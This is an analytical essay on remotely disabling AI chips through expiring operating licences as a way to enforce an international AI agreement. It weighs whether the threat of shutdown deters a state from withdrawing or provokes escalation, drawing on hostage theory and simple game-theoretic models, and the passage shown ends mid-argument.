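# Remote Shutdown of AI Chips and Withdrawal from an AI Agreement: Deterrence or Escalation

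## How AI chips could be shut down remotely, and what leaving an agreement means

Remote shutdown of AI chips means remotely stopping the processors that train and run AI systems, or slowing them almost to a halt. Researchers have proposed it as a way to enforce an international agreement limiting AI development. In most versions, each chip needs an operating licence, which is a signed, time-limited digital permission. If the next licence is withheld, the chip does little or no work after the current one expires.

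Suppose a member of such an agreement gives notice that it is leaving. It owns a few hundred thousand AI chips in data centres on its own soil, but the chips need licences signed by the other members to run. If those members stop signing, the chips will stop working within days or weeks. Foreseeing this might keep the state in the agreement, or it might push the state to replace the chips, build in secret or retaliate, possibly years before any member gives notice.

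No AI treaty with such a mechanism exists. The closest thing is the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of AI training runs and monitors chips. Under its withdrawal article, the remaining members could stop approving licences for the chips of a country that leaves. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

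### Why chips are the proposed point of control

An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are not. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes four properties that make compute easier to control. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in big data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold them, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. They are also quantifiable, since they can be counted and their performance measured in operations per second. Finally, very few firms make them. Nvidia designs most data-centre AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *The Architecture of AI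 Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90% as of 2023.

For remote shutdown, the small number of chipmakers matters most, because somebody has to build the lock into the chip, or load it on, before a state comes to rely on that chip. A handful of cooperating firms could do that for nearly the whole world supply. This may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points to China's sustained investment in its own chipmaking and better algorithms that keep lowering the compute a given capability requires. Developers have also begun to train models across scattered sites, which makes a training run harder to see from outside. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, that trend should hurt monitoring more than licensing,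 because a licence binds each chip separately, wherever the other chips are.

### Inside an operating licence

Any licensing scheme has a licence, a meter that tracks how much of it the chip has used, and some way of throttling the chip when nothing is left. The most detailed hardware design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip and puts every circuit in charge of some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each circuit runs through the same cycle:

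1. The manufacturer hardwires a public key into the circuit. Keys of this type come in pairs: whoever has the private key can sign a message, and the public key lets anyone check the signature but not forge one. The private key stays with the key holder, the state or body whose signature a licence needs.
2. The circuit generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to the key holder.
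3. The key holder, if willing, signs a licence valid for that number only, so an old licence is useless a second time.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every authorised operation takes one off the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks the logic it controls until a new licence arrives. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

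Ten thousand such circuits would occupy about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Having so many makes tampering harder, because an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary logic packed in next to them.

The arrangement is a deadman's switch because, according to Petrie, nobody can count on getting an "off" signal to a chip that sits in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. When the chip needs regular permission to keep running, its owner gains nothing by isolating it. The owner can stay licensed without a live connection, since someone could carry the random numbers out and the licences back on a storage device.

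A licence can expire on a calendar date, which requires a clock that the owner cannot set back, or after a set amount of use. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, uses the second method in an earlier and simpler scheme that checks the licence in firmware, the low-level code a chip loads when it starts. Each licence is a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 to 2 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use up in six or seven days.

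Designs differ on what happens next. Petrie's chips halt, while Ansari reports a design from RAND, an American research institute, called "offline licensing", in which a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its computing performance. The difference hardly matters for frontier training, since a hundred thousand chips at 1% do the work of a thousand at full performance. "Offline licensing" has also become the general name for such schemes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which a national regulator or treaty body issues each chip a finite compute budget and can impose a pause by refusing to renew the budgets.

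Parts of this are already in commercial use. Intel sells licences for some chip functions, and NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software runs at full capacity for twenty minutes without a licence before its performance drops. But unlike a state leaving an arms agreement, these customers are at most trying to avoid a fee, and they want to keep dealing with the supplier.

Short licences make a shutdown take effect quickly, but they also let a broken link or an administrative error stop lawful work, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days. Long licences make such interruptions less likely but give a departing state more time before its chips stop working. A government planning its exit could also hoard licences. To prevent this, the firmware design has the regulator require proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before issuing new ones. Someone must also decide whether one state, several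 states jointly, or an international body signs the licences. The circuitry works the same way in each case.

### Other ways to cut a state off

Writers on chip policy often discuss operating licences alongside three other measures, and each would have a different effect on a state leaving an agreement. The readiness grades below are Ansari's.

| Measure | What a leaving state would lose | Readiness |
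|---|---|---|
| Lapse of operating licences | Chips it already has, on its own soil | Requires research and development |
| Location lock | Chips that cannot show they are in a permitted place | Software location checks near-term; tamper-resistant versions require research and development |
| Suspension of cloud accounts | Computing power it rents from providers abroad | Deployable now |
| Halt to new sales | Future chips only | Deployable now |

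A location lock depends on checking where the chip is. Servers at known sites send the chip a challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, recommends such checks against smuggling, and CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require security mechanisms on exported chips. Unlike smuggled chips, the chips of a country that leaves an agreement have not moved, so a location lock affects them only if someone changes which locations are permitted.

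Export licences can also be confused with operating licences. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a chip, and it applies mainly at the point of sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes American rules under which applicants must certify, for instance, that total shipments to China will not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Exporters must also check the final customer and the intended use. These rules don't give the exporter a way to stop the chip after it is sold. An operating licence is a file that the chip checks repeatedly while it runs. CNAS lists the use of chips in violation of international agreements among the things such a licence could stop.

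### How close the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, graded twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Off-switches built into chips "require R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gives remote disablement the same grade for its engineering but rates it "speculative" politically, because many states would find it unacceptable for a few foreign actors to hold that power. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the firms had started that April, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

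Other estimates are similar. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. FlexHEG, the proposal in the title, is a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check or enforce agreed rules. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the readiness of hardware-enabled mechanisms as "low" and that of controls on a whole data centre, including kill-switches, as "high". The high readiness of data-centre controls helps less than it appears to when a state leaves the agreement, because that state controls the building.

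Firmware could be deployed much faster. Petrie thought in 2024 that a basic version might reach existing chips within a year, including chips already sold if their owners installed the update. But firmware offers weaker protection against anyone with physical access and good equipment.

How much that weakness matters depends on whether the owner fears discovery. A member that tampers with its chips while claiming to comply has to avoid discovery, so seals that reveal tampering may be enough to restrain it. Ansari proposes this standard, by analogy with nuclear inspection. A state that has announced it is leaving has little to lose from discovery, and its engineers can work on the locks openly for months. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction: evidence of tampering is enough for verification, but guaranteeing how someone will use a chip in future requires an enclosure that permanently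 disables the chip when someone breaks in. Remotely shutting down the chips of a state that has left therefore depends on the harder and less mature version of the technology. Editing circuits one chip at a time across hundreds of thousands of chips does look economically implausible, even for a great power. Ansari worries more about a back door that a state plants during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run.

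### What leaving an agreement means

Arms treaties generally allow their members to withdraw. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives each party the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The withdrawing party must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and say what the events were. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed withdrawal on the same grounds with six months' notice, and the United States withdrew on those grounds in 2002. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice but no reasons. Under the first two treaties, the departing state judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy, which is presumably why great powers were willing to sign.

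A withdrawal clause does not always prevent disputes. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT with immediate effect, relying on a notice it had given and then suspended ten years earlier. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. Leaving the clause out would not prevent disputes either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty without one only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be a ground, within narrow limits. Finke finds it hard to foresee what would qualify under an AI agreement, but suggests that one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

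Finke recommends a notice period of four months for an AI agreement, about the time the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider who had just acquired the chips. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey. But Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, and sets apart the case where they hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure. In that case, members must decide whether to keep renewing the leaver's licences until the notice period ends, a problem that did not arise under older treaties. If they do, the leaver has four months of full computing power in which to stockpile licences and try to defeat the locks. If they stop on the day of the notice, they penalise a state for using a right the treaty gives it, and other members may conclude that announcing an exit is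 unwise.

*Open withdrawal* means leaving in this announced way, normally under the withdrawal clause. A *covert violation* means secretly breaking the agreement while remaining a member, for example by training a forbidden model on chips that inspectors do not know about. The announcement of an open withdrawal can trigger a shutdown. A covert violator keeps receiving licences for its declared chips until somebody detects the breach, and its undeclared chips may never have had a lock.

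A state's *exit cost* is what it loses by leaving an agreement rather than staying. Finke assumes an ordinary treaty, where the material loss is minor and states comply mainly to protect their reputation. Licences could make the material loss very large. If 60% of a state's computing power is in licensed chips, it keeps 40% after a full shutdown, or 40.6% if those chips fall to 1% of their normal performance. The obvious reason to leave an agreement that limits AI training is to train a larger model, and the shutdown would remove much of the computing power the state wanted to use for that. However, the size of the loss depends on the lock working, and each unlicensed chip the state acquires before leaving reduces the share it loses.

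One view is that the threat of remote shutdown deters withdrawal, because a state that would lose much of its computing power by leaving will stay, which makes it safer for the others to comply. A second view is that it provokes escalation, because no major power will tolerate such dependence for long, and trying to escape it would lead to the secret building and retaliation that the agreement was supposed to prevent. A third view is that a shutdown power is unnecessary if monitoring is good enough, since members who learn of a breach or an exit in time can respond by other means. The technology allows for this third option. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements in which chips only prove what they are doing from agreements in which chips block forbidden uses, and treats discretionary enforcement as something states could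 add to either.

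## The case that the threat keeps states in

An agreement to limit AI could benefit every member and still fail, because each suspects that the others will leave once it suits them. In 2025 an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American Vice President, whether the United States would consider a pause if AI became too risky. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, treat his answer as an example of an old difficulty in diplomacy. It is close to what political scientists call a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but both know that one of them will later have reason to break it.

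Monitoring can show that a rival is complying today, but not that it will still be a member next year. The argument for remote shutdown is that if a state agrees to let the other members disable its AI chips if it leaves, they have a reason to believe it will stay. That makes it safer for them to restrain themselves in return.

### Hostages and believable promises

The idea is old. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Schelling (1980) noted that distrustful rulers used to exchange hostages, drink wine from the same glass, and meet in public places where neither could massacre the other. In strategic theory, a *hostage* is anything valuable, not necessarily a person, that one party puts in another's power to make a promise believable.

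One of Schelling's examples is the corporation's legal right to be sued. Textbooks list this as a privilege, which makes sense because nobody would lend to a firm that no court could force to repay. In another example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but nothing would hold the prisoner to that promise once he was free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something shameful, which would give the kidnapper material for blackmail. The firm and the prisoner both gain by becoming easier to hurt. By the same reasoning, a state whose chips need other states' signatures to run can make a credible promise that a fully self-sufficient state cannot.

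A hostage also doesn't have to leave home. Schelling imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left, as a guarantee against an American surprise attack. But nuclear missiles already provided much the same guarantee, since each side could strike the other's children at home. Licensed chips would also stay where they are, and the other members would hold only the signatures that license them.

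As in nuclear deterrence, the threatened target is on the country's own territory, but the stakes are much lower. Stopping a country's AI chips would do serious economic and military damage, but it would not destroy cities. The threat is more believable because a key holder could carry it out more easily, but a determined government might also decide to bear the loss.

In the 1980s the economists Beth and Robert Yarbrough applied the idea of hostages to trade between states, which also lack a court that can reliably enforce their bargains. They found that enforcement differs with the kind of agreement. Two governments can rely on economic hostages and collateral. Members of a large multilateral agreement, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, tolerate some breaches and answer others with retaliatory trade measures, while members of a small, close group, such as the European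 Economic Community, expect full compliance from one another. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would look most like the two-party case, because no third party could compel either of them.

### Testing chips as hostages

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea of hostages to the economics of ordinary contracts. Williamson distinguishes credible commitments, which parties make to support an alliance or an exchange, from credible threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage over a rival. A lock on AI chips is a commitment when a state accepts it in return for similar restraint from its rivals, but a threat when a supplier adds it to exported chips without the buyer's consent. Hostage theory gives the buyer no reason to want a lock imposed in this way.

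In Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the basic example is a supplier who must buy specialised equipment before knowing whether the customer will take the goods. Suppose the equipment costs 10 and has no other use. Making the goods costs another 20, and they turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. Williamson's formulas then give the following results:

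- If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge about 35.5 to break even. The customer cancels whenever the goods are worth less than that, although they cost only 20 to make.
- If the customer forfeits a hostage worth 10 on cancelling, and the supplier receives its full value, the price falls to 30. The customer cancels only when the goods are worth less than 20, and comes out ahead on average.

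So a party can benefit from giving a hostage even when nobody demands one. In an AI agreement, the benefit is restraint from rivals rather than a lower price, and a state can obtain it by making its own exit damaging to itself.

A good hostage must be valuable to the giver but should have little or no value to the taker. According to Parisi (2017), this second condition distinguishes a hostage from collateral. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because the taker will be less tempted to invent a breach and keep her.

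Williamson holds the second condition less strictly than the image suggests. A hostage that the taker does not want is enough to show in advance that the giver is reliable, but it does not compensate the taker after a breach. If the supplier in the example got nothing from the forfeited hostage, the price would be about 33, which is better than 35.5 but worse than 30.

A state that accepts remote shutdown puts a valuable asset at risk. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that if trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, with cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No state could replace that many chips in a few months. Belfield proposes that only states that meet international safeguards be allowed to import new chips, which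 would give states an incentive to join. Operating licences would extend that incentive to the chips a state already has, which are harder to give up than chips it has not yet received.

The other members could still misjudge how much the hostage matters. Schelling pointed out that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy court may be unable to prove that he is fond of her. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, describes how King Stephen of England held the young son of a baron, John Marshal. Stephen overestimated how much Marshal valued the boy. Marshal broke his word anyway, and Stephen then would not kill the boy.

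Members can value chips held hostage more easily than they could judge a ruler's affection for a human hostage, because they can count the chips and measure their performance. They will know much less about how many unlicensed chips a state has hidden, or how much its leaders would give up in a crisis. The chips also lose value as they age. If Petrie and Aarne are right about how fast that happens, a state that stopped buying licensed chips would have little frontier computing power left to lose after about four years.

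The chips are useless to the taker only if the taker is not a rival. Williamson's supplier does not compete with the customer, but a key holder may be the state's main rival in AI. A rival gains from every chip that stops, even though it cannot run the chip, sell it or carry it away.

Chips are therefore most likely to fail the condition about seizure on a pretext. In commerce, the party holding a hostage may provoke a breach or rely on a technicality to keep it, which Williamson calls contrived cancellation. A key holder could accuse a complying member of running a hidden data centre, or find a fault in its licence requests. Because no treaty can foresee how AI will develop, the members will also have to revise the rules, and a key holder could refuse to renew anyone's licences until it got the revision it wanted. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled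 Guarantees*, worry that states with a veto over chip updates could extract excessive concessions in this way.

Abuse of the shutdown power would be unfair, and the risk of it also weakens the deterrent. Schelling argues in "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that a threat of pain works only with an *assurance*, a believable promise that whoever complies will be spared. If a state expects to lose its chips whether it stays or leaves, the threat gives it no reason to stay.

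Several arrangements could strengthen the assurance but would somewhat weaken the threat. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a licence from any one of several major states suffice, so that a shutdown happens only if all of them refuse. Anyone seeking a shutdown on a pretext would then have to convince every one of those states. But a single friendly state could keep a leaver's chips running, and a leaver that was one of the signers could license its own. Williamson's remedies for the commercial problem include arbitration and having both parties expose assets to each other. If two blocs signed each other's licences, neither could abuse its position without risking its own chips, though the same risk would make each hesitate before punishing a real exit.

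### How automatic expiry makes the threat credible

The target of a threat may not believe it, because the target can foresee that punishment would hurt the punisher and come too late to prevent the act. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement or discretion in carrying out the threat. Banks fit time locks to their vaults for this reason, and some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock.

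To impose ordinary sanctions, a government has to decide on them, find a legal basis and bring its allies along, and it can delay at every stage. Chips that need an operating licence, by contrast, stop unless the key holder renews it, so a key holder that is divided, busy or reluctant to be seen punishing anyone carries out the threat by doing nothing. To spare a departing state, the key holder would have to sign a renewal that helps that state abandon the agreement, and defend the decision at home.

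Open withdrawal also suits this kind of threat. Schelling recommends tying threats to overt acts rather than intentions, and a formal notice of withdrawal is a written, dated act by the leaving state. That state knows when its licences run out, so it has what Schelling calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage, by suspending the notice. Gradual pressure also helps. Schelling remarks that tenants are easier to remove by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them forcibly. A landlord may be reluctant to use force, but cutting off the water is a smaller step, and the tenants decide how long to endure it.

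An operating licence gives less protection against coercion than a time lock on a bank vault. A clerk cannot open a time-locked vault early, even under threat, but a key holder can sign a new licence at any moment, and a state leaving the agreement knows whom to pressure.

A stronger reason to believe the threat is that the key holder would benefit from carrying it out. Stopping a departing state's chips slows the AI project that the others fear, whereas killing a human hostage does nothing to protect the killer. Schelling notes that jail can both discourage crime through the threat of hardship and physically restrain people who commit it anyway. Remote shutdown has the same two uses. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that hardware controls in general should prevent violations as well as deter them, because AI could do so much harm that a penalty imposed afterwards would be meaningless.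 But the benefit to the key holder also makes seizure on a pretext tempting, and it is hard to see how a design could keep the benefit and remove the temptation.

Several costs could still lead a key holder to renew:

- **Retaliation in kind.** If the leaver signs licences for the key holder's chips, it can stop signing as well.
- **Harm to civilians.** Hospitals, banks and electricity grids may depend on the same chips as the forbidden training run, and the public might blame whoever withheld the signature. Aarne and Petrie discuss keeping chips for everyday services in a restricted mode that blocks AI research, but regard such a mode as technically very hard to build at first.
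- **Lost sales.** Other countries would see that the chips can be stopped and might buy elsewhere.
- **Fear of war.** A nuclear-armed state might treat the shutdown as an attack.
- **Hope of a settlement.** While talks continue, one more week's licence looks like a small price for bringing the leaver back.

The last of these may do the most damage, because short licences turn one large decision into many small ones and each extension seems harmless. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves the decision to the remaining members. A stricter text could limit extensions by ending the leaver's licences on a fixed date and requiring every key holder's signature to restart them. This would make the threat easier to believe, but any single key holder could then block a settlement that all the others wanted.

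### A model of when staying pays

In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie set out a simple game that shows how large a deterrent would have to be. Two blocs have joined an AI agreement, and each can keep to it or defect. When one defects and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race to build the most powerful AI. The game has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of a world in which both comply. It is set at 1, and the other values are relative to it.
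- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that defects first wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. The first defector can therefore expect the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. Staying in is stable when this comes to less than the value of compliance:

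U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

As an example, Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. The first two terms multiply to 1.35, so the agreement is stable as long as P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. Defecting would make sense only if a state thought it was almost three times as likely to win as to lose. If P(doom) is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.70.

The value of winning, U(W), matters more, and nobody can measure it. Aarne and Petrie reason that a state largely content with what it has would put U(W) near 1, while a state that valued every additional resource equally might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. At U(W) = 2, the threshold drops to 0.56, just above even odds. Their figure for P(doom) draws on a 2023 survey in which the median respondent among 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They double that estimate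 because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than AI development in general. But the game depends on the risk that governments perceive, which could be much higher or lower than the researchers' estimate.

The appendix also wrongly states that cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if P(doom) > 1/U(W). Setting P(W|D) to 1, the worst case, in the inequality gives the correct condition, P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two conditions agree only when U(W) is 2. At U(W) = 4, the printed threshold is a catastrophe risk of 0.25, while the correct one is 0.75, so anyone using the printed condition would badly overestimate how stable an agreement is when the prize is large. The 0.74 threshold comes from the full inequality and is unaffected.

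### Adding a shutdown

Aarne and Petrie model covert defection, in which the first defector gains a lead because the other side takes time to notice. Open withdrawal gives no such lead, since the others know at once. A state that withdraws openly and still has a good chance of winning must have some other advantage, such as better models or secret preparations. Their game also omits remote shutdown, but one more term can represent it.

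Suppose U(W) = 2, P(doom) = 0.1, and a state would have a 0.7 chance of winning after it left. Leaving pays 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26, which is more than the 1 it gets by staying. Now suppose that a shutdown works with probability q, and that a working shutdown cuts the chance of winning to 0.3. The average chance of winning is then 0.7 − 0.4q, and staying is better when

2 × 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.4q) < 1

This holds once q exceeds about 0.36. With these numbers, which are invented but not extreme, even a threat that would probably fail is enough to keep the state in. This is perhaps the best argument for the deterrence view, because deterrence then requires neither perfect locks nor certainty that the key holders would act.

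A shutdown works only if the key holder withholds the licence and the lock then resists the departing state's engineers. If the locks hold with probability 0.8, the key holder needs to refuse renewal with a probability of only about 0.45 to deter withdrawal. If the locks hold half the time, that probability rises to 0.72.

The result depends heavily on how much the state wants to win. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes only U(W).

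| Value of winning (staying = 1) | Payoff from leaving without a shutdown | Shutdown probability needed to keep the state in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | None; it stays anyway |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2.52 | Even a certain shutdown is too weak |

The threat changes a state's decision only when U(W) is between about 1.6 and 3.7. Below that range, the danger of a race is enough to keep the state in. Above it, the state prefers a 0.3 chance of winning to remaining a member, so it leaves even if it is sure to lose its licensed chips.

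The damage a shutdown does matters just as much. A state's *switchable compute* is the part of its AI computing power that others could shut down remotely. If the state has enough other chips that a working shutdown leaves it with a 0.5 chance of winning instead of 0.3, q has to exceed 0.72 when U(W) is 2. If the shutdown leaves it with a chance above 0.56, no value of q is high enough.

### What the model leaves out

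The calculation sets the value of membership at 1, however much power the other members hold over the state's chips. A government that fears abuse of that power would value membership less. If the prospect of a wrongful shutdown lowers the value of staying from 1 to 0.8, the required q in the main example rises from 0.36 to 0.64. More reliable locks do not solve this problem, because they would work just as well against a member in good standing.

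Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would presumably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, leaving becomes less risky and the required q rises to 0.56.

The game also has only a single moment of choice, but a real government could stay in the agreement for years while it stockpiled unlicensed chips and studied the locks, then leave once it judged that q had fallen far enough. The threat would have delayed its exit but not prevented it, though the delay might be quite valuable if the other members used the time to make AI safer.

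Finally, the two sides in the game are identical, unlike real states. With Aarne and Petrie's example figures, leaving would be worth 1.08 to a state well ahead in AI that had a 0.8 chance of winning, so they suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make membership more attractive. States also differ in how exposed they are to a shutdown. In the example with U(W) = 2, a state that imports all its chips and has a 0.2 chance of winning would get only 0.36 by leaving, so it would stay without any threat. The state with the best chance of winning may well make its own chips and sign its own licences, so the q it faces could be close to zero.

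## The case that the threat provokes what it is meant to prevent

A state with licensed chips can try to make a shutdown harmless while it is still a member of the agreement. The key holder will probably notice, and must then decide whether to shut down the chips before it loses the ability to. Those who expect the threat to backfire think these moves would determine the outcome. They can draw on a large literature about why threats fail and why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

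### Why a complying state may still be afraid

Threats between states fail more often than they work. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites three counts of American threats, with success rates of 18%, 29% and 31%. States stronger than their targets got what they demanded only 36% of the time, so weakness can't explain most of the failures.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a state may resist a stronger state's threat, even one it believes, to protect its reputation. Giving in would show that pressure works on it and could invite more demands. The stronger state could make up for this by asking for less or compensating the target, but its strength makes it likely to underestimate what the target stands to lose, so it offers too little.

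In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro look instead at the stronger state's promises. Its threats are easy to believe because it would probably win a fight, but that same strength makes it hard to believe its assurance that it will stop at one demand. To test this, they gave 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025, in which China demands sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. They varied whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or made further demands. Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

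The experiment also gives the deterrence side some support. On balance, greater Chinese power made respondents more willing to give in, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the assurance. But Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent was unsure at the start whether China would carry out its threat. When a threat is already believable, extra power may add little to it and mainly weaken the assurance. Automatic licence expiry could well be such a threat.

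Operating licences expire automatically, which makes the threat of shutdown easy to believe but also makes it harder to keep the assurance that loyal members will be spared. In ordinary deterrence, the state making the threat shows restraint by doing nothing, whereas a key holder has to sign a new licence each time the old one runs out. On the other hand, each renewal adds to a record of restraint. After two years of weekly licences, a key holder would have spared the other state about a hundred times.

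The value of such a record depends on why the key holder kept renewing. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that good behaviour under constraint reveals little about how a state will behave once the constraint has gone. A key holder that renews while it needs the other state's exports might be less willing to renew after it finds another supplier. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after the United States and Britain worked hard to persuade Muammar Qaddafi that he would be safe. Eight years later, their air power helped to topple him.

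Pauly calls the trade-off between threats and promises the assurance dilemma, and uses the history of nuclear bargaining to identify three reasons a target might expect punishment even if it complied. One is that the same punishment may be used in several disputes. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. A key holder could likewise withhold licences because of a dispute over trade or territory, even from a state that had kept every rule about AI.

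The target may also face several parties that can punish it, as Iran did when it negotiated with the United States while Israel might still attack. If a licence needs every key holder's signature, a state has to satisfy all of them. Lastly, complying reveals information. Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programmes, and Saddam Hussein concluded that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". A state that declares its data centres to license the chips in them also shows its opponents which sites they could threaten next.

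Pauly also describes remedies. Negotiators can separate their demands so that each concession buys some relief, restrain allies who might punish anyway, and share what they already know with the target. An AI agreement could apply the first remedy by listing the only breaches for which members may withhold a licence. That would help only as long as the key holder respected the list.

Hawaii's history shows how dependence can lead to new demands. In 1876 the Kingdom of Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States, and its sugar industry came to rely on American buyers. When the agreement was due for renewal, the United States demanded exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Chip licences would come up for renewal far more often, but a great power could resist such a demand much better than a small island kingdom could.

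### Leverage that runs out

Fear of further demands gives a state a reason to replace its licensed chips, which creates a problem for the key holder. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, examines the general form of this problem. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement should always leave both better off. The paper gives two main reasons why rational states may still fight. One is that each state hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. The other is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to restraint later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has good odds. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect an attack.

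Suppose a state has 100 units of computing power, 80 of them switchable, and each year it replaces 20 of the switchable units with chips that nobody else can stop. The state is the rising power in Fearon's sense, and the key holder is the declining one. The table gives the damage from a shutdown in unit-years (one unit of computing power lost for one year), assuming the state keeps replacing chips at the same pace afterward. The last column uses the earlier chances of winning, 0.3 after a full shutdown and 0.7 without one, assuming even steps between them.

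| Start of year | Switchable units | Unit-years lost if the shutdown comes now | State's chance of winning after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 200 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the key holder waits one year, it loses a quarter of the units it can shut down but two fifths of the damage it could do. In year one, it would therefore want to stop the state from replacing its chips. It could refuse to sign licences unless the state cancels its orders for other chips, so that a threat meant to deter withdrawal would be used to deter purchases. It could also immediately demand the concessions it expects to want later, or shut down all 80 units while that would still do damage.

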